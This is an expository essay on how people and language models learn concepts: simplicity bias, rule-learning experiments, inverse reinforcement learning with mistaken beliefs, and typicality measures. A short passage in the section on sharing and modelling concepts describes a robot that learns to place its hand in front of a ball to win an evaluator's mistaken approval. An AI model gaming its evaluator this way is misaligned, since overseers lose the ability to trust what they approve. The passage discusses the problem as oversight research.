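After one round, the learner still gives another blue square a 45% chance of being wudsy, even though the only blue square so far was not. The correct rule becomes the most probable only after more exceptions appear.

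Goodman and colleagues show the same trade-off on nine objects with four features. Some one-feature rules classify seven of the objects correctly, and a four-feature rule classifies all nine correctly. With *b* = 1, the two most probable rules use one feature each, and both have a posterior probability of 0.234. With *b* = 6, the four-feature rule is the most probable at 0.059, and those two rules have 0.027 each. All these values are low because the probability is spread over many rules.

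### Language models on the same task

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) looked for Feldman's effect in four language models of that year. They defined a new word, "bnik", with ten positive and ten negative examples, such as "There are 15 apples. Alice has 10 of the apples." The model then had to say whether Alice had bnik of the apples in a new case. They measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three. They tested 18 rules at each of five levels of complexity, with 1,000 questions for each rule.

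All four models did worse on more complex rules. From the first level of complexity to the fifth, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2 72B was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Some of the longer rules also compared Alice's share with a fraction of the total, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop.

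In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared language models directly with people. They took the "wudsy" task and its human data from a large experiment by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, and described the objects in words. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only Boolean operators such as "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 needed quantifiers because they depended on the rest of the set, as "the only blue object" does. Each learner saw a list of 25 sets of one to five objects, and about 22 people had worked through each list.

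Their first experiment measured accuracy. The table gives the proportion of correct labels on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had the most evidence.

| Learner | Boolean rules | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian model | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The second experiment asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set. On the Boolean problems, its labels agreed with its stated rules 96% of the time, but by the end it had found a rule equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the problems, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model's most probable rule. GPT-4's rules were also longer. For "circle or blue", it gave the equivalent rule "blue or (yellow or green circle)". On the quantifier problems, it never found an equivalent rule. For "same color as another object", it listed large circles, medium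 triangles and small circles that weren't green, a rule that fitted only 39% of the labels it had seen.

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, since the Bayesian model's settings had also been fitted to human data. The tuned model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the Bayesian model did. It tended to make the same mistakes as people at the same points in a list. A version tuned on the correct labels explained only 57.6%, so learning the rules well wasn't enough to make its answers resemble people's.

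The fourth experiment tested whether the tuning had only taught the model tricks for particular rules. A version trained without 20 of the rules predicted people's answers to those 20 about as well as the version trained on all the rules. But the tuning made almost no difference on two further rules, which depended on whether a shape has the majority or minority colour, an idea that none of the 112 rules used.

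These results support the claim that a language model can fit human rule learning at least as well as the best Bayesian model. They provide less evidence about models as developers release them, because the close fit came from a model trained on human answers to this task. An auditor who found that a model trained this way learned like a person couldn't assume the same of the model before that training.

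### Do people prefer short rules?

Loo and colleagues suggest that people may not have a strong bias for short rules. Like GPT-4, people might keep adding features to a rule to cover each new example, and their accuracy alone wouldn't show whether they do this. The original experimenters asked participants for their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to tell.

Lake and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. They trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model, as they did for the number game, and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning shows where people depart from the Bayesian model.

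For the "wudsy" task, they began with a grammar that favours short rules. Fine-tuning then moved the network towards even simpler rules. The rules that best described its answers contained 2.2 fewer operations on average. For example, when the true rule was "the largest blue object in the set", people and the tuned network both partly accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest.

The researchers found a similar shift with four of Shepard's six types, using answers from 48 younger and 48 older adults. After the first block of trials, a one-feature rule best described the network's answers in 2% of cases before fine-tuning, 17% when the network was imitating younger adults, and 5% when it was imitating older adults.

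The hybrid network predicted people's answers on the "wudsy" task better than any of the 21 Bayesian models that Piantadosi and colleagues had compared. The best of those models had treated about half the labels as random noise. Lake and colleagues included no noise in their Bayesian model and relied on fine-tuning to account for people's errors, and some of the apparent noise turned out to be predictable. The Bayesian stage was still essential, since a network trained only on human answers did far worse than the Bayesian models.

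The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Lake and colleagues could describe the network's answers only with rules from the Bayesian model's own hypothesis space, so they may have missed the kind of patchwork that Loo and colleagues have in mind. GPT-4's stated rules are evidence about GPT-4 but only suggestive about people. The evidence for a preference for simple rules is stronger early in learning. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found that people first learned a simple rule that covered most cases but not the exceptions. They did this much less when the training moved from simple cases to complex ones.

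### When two rules fit the same examples

A simplicity bias matters to an auditor mainly when the training examples fit both the intended rule and a simpler one. For instance, most of the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues fitted both "requests with violent words" and "requests that would hurt someone". A model that favours simple rules should learn whichever of the two is simpler.

Wang and colleagues showed that models learn simple rules more accurately. Their results don't test this prediction, because they don't show which rule a model chooses when a simple and a complex one fit equally well. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested that choice. GPT-4 was given strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three particular digits. It then had to label a string on which the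 rules disagreed. Across 50 prompts for each condition, its answers mostly followed the first digit when both rules fitted the examples, and agreed more with the majority rule when only that rule fitted.

This is the basic design for an audit of ambiguous training data. However, the simple rule here always concerned the first digit, and GPT-4 might favour whatever comes first in a string. A version in which the simple rule copies the fourth digit would help to exclude that possibility.

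Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences of symbols. In some sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in others it depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can reproduce any pattern that a rule using one can, but transformers trained on both kinds of sequence used the one-symbol rule when it was enough. Transformers trained only on the three-symbol kind did not use the simpler rule even when it was enough.

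The researchers explain this without assuming a prior that favours simplicity, since both kinds of sequence were equally common in training. With three symbols, the short dependence has 6 adjustable probabilities and the long one has 54. The long one can produce many more patterns, so it gives less probability to each, and a sequence that fits both is evidence for the short one. A model's simplicity bias may therefore depend on whether its training included simple cases of the relevant kind.

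Models also don't always find the simplest explanation when they have to state one. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, facts about invented kinds of creature and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. All the models got more than 80% of the easiest problems right, which needed a single hypothesis. On harder ones, they often gave hypotheses that explained everything but weren't the simplest available. A real-world equivalent would be saying that rats are mammals and squirrels are mammals when "all rodents are mammals" covers both.

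### Simple in which language?

The main objection to using simplicity to make predictions is that a rule's length depends on the language it is written in, and nobody knows which language a model uses. In a language with words for colours and shapes, the rule "blue" names one feature, and "(blue and circle) or (green and square)" names four. Suppose another language has the word "matched" for exactly the objects that the longer rule covers. In that language, the longer rule is a single word, and "blue" becomes "(matched and circle) or (not matched and square)".

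The problem shows up in the experiments. The Bayesian model has a single operator for "if and only if", so it easily learned the three Boolean rules that amount to "blue if and only if circle" or its opposite. GPT-4 found none of them, and for one it proposed "green or triangle", which fitted only 53% of the labels. In *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Leroy Wang (2025) compared "more than" rules with "less than" rules at five stages of a model's training. The model was more accurate on "more than" at every stage, though the grammar has one operator for each. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) found that neural networks and the language-of-thought account make similar predictions about difficulty, but the agreement varies substantially with the operators the language contains.

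The pattern of difficulty is evidence about which language people use, so the objection isn't decisive. Suppose people had a basic operator for "one or the other but not both". They could then write Shepard's hardest rule with only three mentions of features, and it should be easier than some of the rules that need six. It is the hardest of all, so people probably don't have that operator as a basic one. Piantadosi and colleagues gave each of their 21 Bayesian models a different set of operators and checked which model best predicted people's answers. An auditor could likewise check which set of operators best predicts a language model's errors.

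Another approach is to study how probable each labelling of the cases is, without using formulas. With three binary features there are eight objects and 2⁸, or 256, ways to label them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* calculates a prior over such labellings for simple networks that learn Boolean functions. This avoids choosing a language for the formulas, but ten binary features already allow 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings, so nobody could list them all for real requests.

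For concepts like harm, a rule's length in English is a poor guide to how simple it is for a model. "Would hurt someone" is a short phrase, but defining it by the words in a request would take an extremely long rule. Defining "contains a violent word" that way would take a much shorter one. If a model already represents harmfulness as a single feature, though, the two rules might be equally simple for it. An auditor therefore can't predict from the rules alone which one a model will learn, and has to run a test like the one with binary digits.

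Such a test can also measure how strongly the model favours one rule. The auditor gives the model examples that fit both rules, then adds exceptions to the favoured one, such as harmless requests with violent words, and counts how many are needed to change the model's answers. In the worked example, "blue" began 50 times as probable as "blue and circle", and each exception divided that ratio by 10, so after two exceptions "blue and circle" was more probable.

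A learner that began with a ratio of 5,000 and divided it by 100 at each exception would also switch after two exceptions, so the count alone can't distinguish the two learners. After the first exception, however, this learner's ratio would be 50 and the other's would be 5, and the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" could reveal the difference.

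## Inferring a person's concepts together with their values

In the experiments so far, someone chose examples to teach a concept. A system can also watch people who aren't teaching it and infer what they want from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that such a system will misjudge people's values if it misjudges their concepts. One of their examples is a person who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that the person has noticed the bike lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

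The argument's first premise is that people picture their situation using the concepts they have in mind, and do what seems best in that picture. The second is that the picture usually leaves things out, because a simpler one takes less effort to use. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) provides good evidence for this, reporting that a model of such simplification predicted which obstacles in a maze people noticed and later remembered. The third premise is that inferring a person's values from their actions requires assuming something about their picture. An observer who assumes the wrong picture will look for values that make the actions sensible in it, and may infer values the person doesn't have. Rane and colleagues conclude that *concept alignment*, or agreement between a system's concepts and people's, has to come before agreement on values.

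### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn the most numerical reward. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is much harder to write down a reward for scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16% to 24% on a measure of quality.

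Inferring a person's reward is more useful than copying their behavior because the reward also applies to situations the system hasn't seen. If someone never eats spinach at home, an observer who infers that they dislike it can predict that they will avoid dishes with spinach in a restaurant.

The standard method applies Bayes' rule to rewards. If ζ is the path that a person took and *R* is a possible reward, then

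p(*R* | ζ) ∝ p(ζ | *R*) p(*R*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood p(ζ | *R*) is the product, over every step of the path, of the probability that someone with reward *R* would take that step. Most methods assume that people choose well but not perfectly. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(*Q*/σ), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and σ is the amount of noise in their choices. If σ is 1 and one action is better than another by 2.2, the person takes the better one about nine times as often.

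To calculate *Q*, the observer has to know what each action leads to. The standard method uses the true facts about the environment, written *T*, and so assumes that the person knows them too. Rane and colleagues replace *T* with the person's own simplified version, *T*′, and infer it together with the reward:

p(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) ∝ p(ζ | *R*, *T*′) p(*R*, *T*′).

### Alice and the bakery

Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some of them are unlocked, so she could walk through, but she doesn't realize this and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew about the unlocked buildings will conclude that she prefers fast food.

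Rane and colleagues turned this story into three small grids, each with a pink goal (the bakery) and a yellow one (the restaurant). Dark blue squares block the way. Light blue squares, called notches, look similar but let people through. Alice can reach the pink goal without using a notch only in the first grid. If she prefers pink but ignores the notches, she goes to pink in the first grid and yellow in the other two.

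A simplified calculation with invented probabilities shows how the two methods interpret these trips. Suppose people who think both goals are reachable go to their favourite with probability 0.9, and people who think only yellow is reachable always go to yellow. Suppose also that the four combinations of preference and attention start out equally probable.

| Hypothesis about Alice | Pink in grid 1 | Yellow in grid 2 | Yellow in grid 3 | Likelihood | Posterior |
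|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.07 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The standard method considers only the first two rows. It divides 0.081 by 0.09 and gives a probability of 0.9 that Alice prefers yellow. The joint method considers all four rows and gives a probability of 0.83 that she prefers pink. Without the first grid, the joint method would give pink a probability of only 0.36, because people who think they have only one option reveal nothing about their preferences by taking it.

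The researchers' own simulations used every step of each path and had the same outcome. The reward-only method was confident that Alice preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink. When the simulated person did notice the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how far apart the two methods' results can be in the true task:

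gap ≤ γ *R*max / (1 − γ)² × *D*.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, *R*max is the size of the largest reward, and *D* measures the largest difference between *T* and *T*′, from 0 to 2. The limit rises quickly as γ approaches 1, but it is too loose to be very informative about the grids. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, mistaking a notch for a wall makes *D* equal to 2 and the limit 180. Total rewards in such a task range only from −10 to 10, so the gap can't exceed 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

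Small mistakes about what a person knows can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that, under the standard models of choice, even an arbitrarily small error in *T* leaves no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such large errors occur.

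### What people infer

Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. Each participant watched replays of four characters' routes through the three grids, one character for each row of the table. They then answered true-or-false questions about whether the character realized they could walk through notches and whether the character preferred the pink goal. For three of the characters, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. For the one who preferred pink but ignored the notches, 70% did.

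Across the four characters, people's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the reward-only method. That difference is weak evidence because it rests on only four data points. The 70% figure is more informative because it comes from the one case in which the reward-only method was confidently wrong, and guessing would give 50%.

However, the instructions told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that the characters always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but doesn't show that they would think of it themselves. GPT-4o similarly did better at the number game when the prompt listed the possible properties. An auditor could give a language model a description of Alice's three trips and ask it the same two questions,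 with and without the hint about notches.

### From grids to roads

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to driving. One simulated driver tended to overlook ice, on which the car slid sideways 40% of the time. The researchers tried to explain the driver's routes with a reward-only method that could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust for noise and impatience. Even the best-fitting model mostly avoided the second of two icy patches, which the driver had visited about as often as the first, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. An auditor could take a poor fit like this as a sign that the person's picture of the situation is inaccurate.

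Banerjee and colleagues then created 215 simulated drivers with different habits of attention and placed them in ten scenes from real roads. Their method reliably recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. But the method was given the drivers' rewards, and the simulated drivers chose what to attend to using the same model that the method used to infer their habits. The researchers leave inferring rewards and attention together, and testing the method on human drivers, to future work.

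### Too many explanations

Even if a person understands their situation perfectly, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Someone might value only arriving at a café, or might also enjoy every step towards it and dislike every step away by the same amount. Rawat and Rust explain that such rewards can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. This is a problem because people infer rewards mainly to predict behaviour in new situations.

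The problem gets worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward can then fit any behaviour. Alice might like exactly the steps she took and choose well. She might hate those steps and always choose what she likes least, or she might have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, and a preference for simplicity doesn't rule any of them out, because each is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself.

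Joint inference excludes these explanations by assuming that people choose sensibly within their own picture. This assumption isn't enough if the picture can be anything, because an observer could explain any path, whatever Alice wants, by supposing that she thought every other route was blocked. The grid calculation worked because it allowed only two pictures, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple list would be inadequate in real settings.

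An observer can narrow the possibilities in several ways. Sometimes the reward is obvious. Professional tennis players want to win, so economists could use their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Watching people in two environments that work differently also helps, provided that they understand both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose which environments to use, so that a few demonstrations are enough. An observer can also look for situations like the first grid with Alice, where a person would have the same options under either concept. Their choices there reveal their values, which the observer can then use to infer the concept from their choices elsewhere.

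A system can also point out what a person may have missed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot tells a person which features they neglected in their first demonstrations, then collects new demonstrations. The method assumes that the person's values stayed the same and only their attention changed.

Inferring concepts and values together still requires assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Experiments like the one with notches could help identify the shared assumptions.

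### Mistaken and inconsistent concepts

An AI that knows a person's concepts still has to decide what to do when those concepts are wrong. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's view of the world will make bad predictions. If it uses a more accurate view, that view may contain nothing that the person's wish refers to.

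Alice's mistake is easier to handle because the bakery is on both her map and the true one. A system can use her map to learn what she wants and the true map to plan a route. Other cases are less clear. *Concept Alignment*, a later paper by Rane and colleagues, describes young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If such a child asks for a fair share of juice, equal amounts in different glasses will seem unfair. Joint inference can identify the child's concept, but it doesn't determine whether fairness should follow that concept or an adult's.

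Some methods also allow for people's inconsistency. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers preferences together with false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. After observing someone choose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. People make similar inferences. In a related experiment, 120 participants who had seen a character choose the café rated temptation as the best explanation when the character later stopped for doughnuts.

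*Alignment Games* (2026) proposes that people and AI systems sort out differences between their concepts as they work together, and aim only for enough mutual understanding to complete the task. They can then leave many disagreements unresolved. However, they may use the same word for different concepts without realizing it.

### Sharing a concept and modelling it

A system *shares* a person's concept if it uses that concept to sort cases and draw conclusions. It *models* the concept if it can work out how the person would sort cases. The joint method models Alice's concept of a building without sharing it. A system that shared the concept would treat every building as a wall and couldn't show her the way to the bakery. The experiments with grids therefore support the claim that a system needs to model people's concepts, but not that it has to share them.

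In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that if an AI system shared people's concepts, talking to it would work like talking to another person, and it would make fewer mistakes that no human would make. They cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian and, in their account, had no concept of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. A system that lacks a concept altogether also can't model it in other people, because the concept won't be among the hypotheses it considers, though the system may be able to learn it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which researchers found chess concepts in the program AlphaZero that people didn't have and taught them to four grandmasters.

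Modelling people matters most when their judgments are used to train the system. Suppose a robot's hand is in front of a ball, and a human evaluator approves because the robot appears to have grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes counting the approval in favour of grasping the ball, since that is what the evaluator thinks happened. A system that shared the evaluator's mistake would learn to put its hand in front of balls.

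A model can apply its own concept well and still model a user's concept badly, or the reverse. Claude, for example, has to meet Anthropic's strict standard on white lies and also understand users whose concept of honesty may differ. An auditor would therefore have to ask it both whether a white lie about a gift is dishonest and whether the user would call it dishonest.

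## Typicality: which birds are the best examples of a bird

The experiments described so far tested which cases a concept covers. Psychologists have also measured typicality, or how good an example of the concept each member is. People rate some members as better examples than others, such as robins over penguins for the concept of a bird, and this is called the *typicality effect*. It matters to an audit because a model could include exactly the same cases in a concept as people do and still treat different members as the most typical.

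### What psychologists measured

The simplest way to measure typicality is to ask people to rate it. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) told participants that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which they would rather own. Participants then rated pictures of cars, chairs and other objects from 1 (a very good example of the category) to 7 (a very poor one).

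Researchers can also name a category, give people half a minute to list its members, and count how many people mention each one. Typical members usually come up most often. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) explains that people also understand sentences about typical members faster, and are quicker to name the category when they see a picture of a typical member.

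People also draw stronger inferences from typical members of a category. In a study by Lance Rips, described in *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays on reasoning, people thought a disease was more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins. A model with the same tendency would generalize further from a warning about a typical case than from one about an unusual case.

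### Family resemblance

To find out what makes a member of a category typical, Rosch and Mervis turned Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance into a number. They chose 20 members from each of six categories, including fruit, vehicles and weapons, and asked each of 400 students to list the attributes of six of them. An attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it. A member's family resemblance was the total score of its attributes.

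Suppose a category contains only guns, knives, bombs and poison. All four can kill, so "can kill" scores 4. "Metal" scores 3, "held in the hand" scores 2, and "explodes" and "dissolves in water" score 1 each. The gun and the knife each get 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points, the bomb gets 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and poison gets 4 + 1 = 5.

In the real data, the ranking by family resemblance closely matched the ranking by typicality, with Spearman correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical weapons (gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade) had nine attributes in common, and the five least typical (poison, scissors, words, foot and screwdriver) had none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure all the members of a category share some defining features because they are thinking of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

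These correlations don't show that overlap causes typicality, because researchers can't vary the attributes of real objects such as guns. So Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings, in which they could control the overlap. People learned strings more easily when they had more overlap, and rated those strings as better examples.

### Graded ratings and sharp boundaries

A category can have better and worse members and still have a sharp boundary. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested categories that have exact definitions, and people gave graded ratings for those too. For example, they rated 3 as a better odd number than 447. Educated adults will also say that 400 is a better even number than 798, though both are divisible by 2.

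Other categories do seem to have vague boundaries. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked one group of students whether items belonged to a category and another group how typical they were, and concluded that natural categories have no clear edges. When people answered questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" more than once, they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

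Typicality ratings look much the same in both situations, so an auditor who has only a model's ratings can't tell whether the concept's boundary is sharp, or where it lies.

### Three ways to score a penguin

Researchers have estimated typicality in language models from the probability of sentences, from distances between activations, and from direct ratings. These methods can give different results for the same model and item.

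The sentence method compares "A robin is a bird" with "A penguin is a bird". Researchers usually convert a sentence's probability into its *perplexity*, which corrects for length:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. Lower perplexity means that the model found the sentence more predictable, and researchers treat this as a sign of higher typicality.

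Suppose a model gives the five words of "A penguin is a bird" the probabilities 0.1, 0.001, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.000004, and the perplexity is 12.0. For "A robin is a bird", suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.0002, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which give a perplexity of 13.8. The penguin appears more typical because its sentence has the lower perplexity. Yet the model gave "bird" a probability of 0.5 in the robin sentence and only 0.2 in the penguin sentence. The penguin sentence has the lower perplexity because the model gave "penguin" a higher probability than "robin" after the opening "A".

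The distance method measures how far an item's activation is from the category name's activation, or from the average activation of all the members. In the invented activations used earlier to explain cosine distance, the robin was 0.20 from "bird" and the penguin 0.62. Researchers can also look for typicality in single units inside a network, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

For direct ratings, the researcher asks the model to rate the penguin on a scale, often several times, and averages the answers. The ratings in the last row of the table are also invented.

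| Method | Robin | Penguin | More typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the sentence | 13.8 | 12.0 | Penguin |
| Cosine distance from "bird" | 0.20 | 0.62 | Robin |
| Direct rating, from 1 to 10 | 9.8 | 4.1 | Robin |

Each method picks up something besides typicality. Perplexity also depends on how common the words are. Distance also depends on which layer the researcher chooses and on the word's other meanings, since a single vector for "bat" represents both the animal and the sports equipment. Direct ratings may partly reflect text about typicality in the model's training data, including the published ratings.

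### Results up to 2025

Early correlations with human typicality were modest. Vemuri and colleagues report an average of 0.29 across 16 categories for distances between vectors from word2vec, an early method of turning words into lists of numbers. In 2021, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz tested 19 newer models, including GPT-2, on sentences such as "football is a sport". The best correlations across ten categories were about 0.40.

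Vemuri and colleagues extended the test to 27 categories. For each category, they averaged its members' vectors and measured how close each member was to the average. The best language model, MiniLM, reached an average correlation of 0.43 with the human data, and GloVe, which is almost as old as word2vec, reached 0.42. The best model trained on images reached only 0.15. A combination of MiniLM and the image model AlexNet reached 0.50, but the researchers fitted it to the human data separately for each category, which can only improve the match.

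Direct ratings have produced higher correlations. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as a 35-year-old living in a given country and to rate members of eight categories for typicality from 1 to 10. They translated the prompts into five languages, averaged ten ratings for each item, and compared the rankings with lists that speakers of each language had produced. The average correlation was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese.

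The low figure for Portuguese may have little to do with the model, because the Portuguese lists came from children, some as young as three, while the model was answering as an adult. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern well. By one estimate, 28% of the training data for GPT-4o is in English and only 2.9% in French, yet the French ratings matched people slightly better than the English ones did.

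Gupta and colleagues also measured how well speakers of different languages agree with one another. The average correlation between French and English speakers was 0.71, so GPT-4o-mini agreed with English speakers about as well as French speakers did. This comparison is rough because they compared the groups of people only on items that appeared in all five lists, often about ten per category. For vegetables, the median correlation between speakers of different languages was 0.15, and for professions it was slightly negative.

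Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to name members of 187 narrower categories, such as kinds of dog or drinking glass rather than kinds of animal. They then gave the same task to eight open models. At best, about a quarter of a model's five most readily produced examples matched people's top five. For "dog", people's top five included the dachshund and the chihuahua, while the best model overall had the beagle and the Siberian husky instead. Some models also invented examples, such as a candelabrum with 13 arms.

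The same study used perplexity to test typicality. For each category, it compared the example that came to people most readily with the one that came least readily, and counted the model as correct if the first made the more predictable sentence. Llama-3.1-70B was correct for 73% of the categories in which people had produced five examples or fewer, and for 61% of those with more than ten, where guessing would score 50%. It also did better when the two examples were further apart in people's responses, which suggests that its perplexity scores reflect human typicality to some extent. Word frequency could explain part of this result, because people may also think of common phrases first.

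### Boundaries without the order inside them

Shani and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took their items from studies by Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by McCloskey and Glucksberg in 1978. In the 2026 version of their paper, they note that they couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method requires access to a model's internal vectors.

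To look for category boundaries, they used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups of nearby points. They asked for as many groups as there were human categories and used *adjusted mutual information* to measure the match, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for static vectors, which a model assigns to words before taking context into account, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

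The match may be weaker than these averages suggest. The static scores for individual datasets, listed in an appendix to the paper, are much lower, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and under 0.1 for every Llama model.

The static vectors only weakly reflected the human typicality order within categories. The table gives Spearman correlations between human typicality and the closeness of each item's static vector to its category.

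| Source of the vectors | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.16 across 552 items is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for under 3% of the variation in the rankings. Shani and colleagues report that the correlations were even weaker at the layers that best separated the categories. That was true of many models but not all. For example, Llama 3 8B's correlation on the 552 items rose from 0.10 to 0.14.

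To explain the difference between models and people, the researchers propose that models compress their concepts more. Grouping items saves information, because "bird" is shorter than a list of species, but it also loses detail. Their measure adds the two costs:

ℒ = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (1/|*X*|) Σ |*e*ᵢ − *ē*|², summed over all items.

Here |*X*| is the number of items, *e*ᵢ is the vector of item *i*, and *ē* is the average vector of the group that contains it. The second term, the *distortion*, is therefore the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The weight β sets how much distortion counts, and the researchers set it to 1. The first term, the *complexity*, is the number of bits that the groups preserve about which item is which:

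*I*(*X*; *C*) = log₂|*X*| − (1/|*X*|) Σ |*c*| log₂|*c*|, summed over all groups,

where |*c*| is the number of items in group *c*. A lower ℒ means a better balance between the two costs.

Suppose four words have vectors with a single number each: 1, 2, 7 and 8. The table compares four ways to group them.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion | ℒ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
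| 1 and 2; 7 and 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 7; 2 and 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Each word alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors had a lower ℒ than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

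At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Human categories are lists of words without vectors, so the measure has to use a model's vectors for both sets of groups. K-means searches those vectors for groups with low distortion, while people formed their categories without seeing them. In the example, someone who had a good reason to put 1 with 7 and 2 with 8 would get a score of 10, however tidy those groups were in their own mind. The comparison shows that human categories don't fit the models' vectors perfectly, but it is weak evidence that people compress less.

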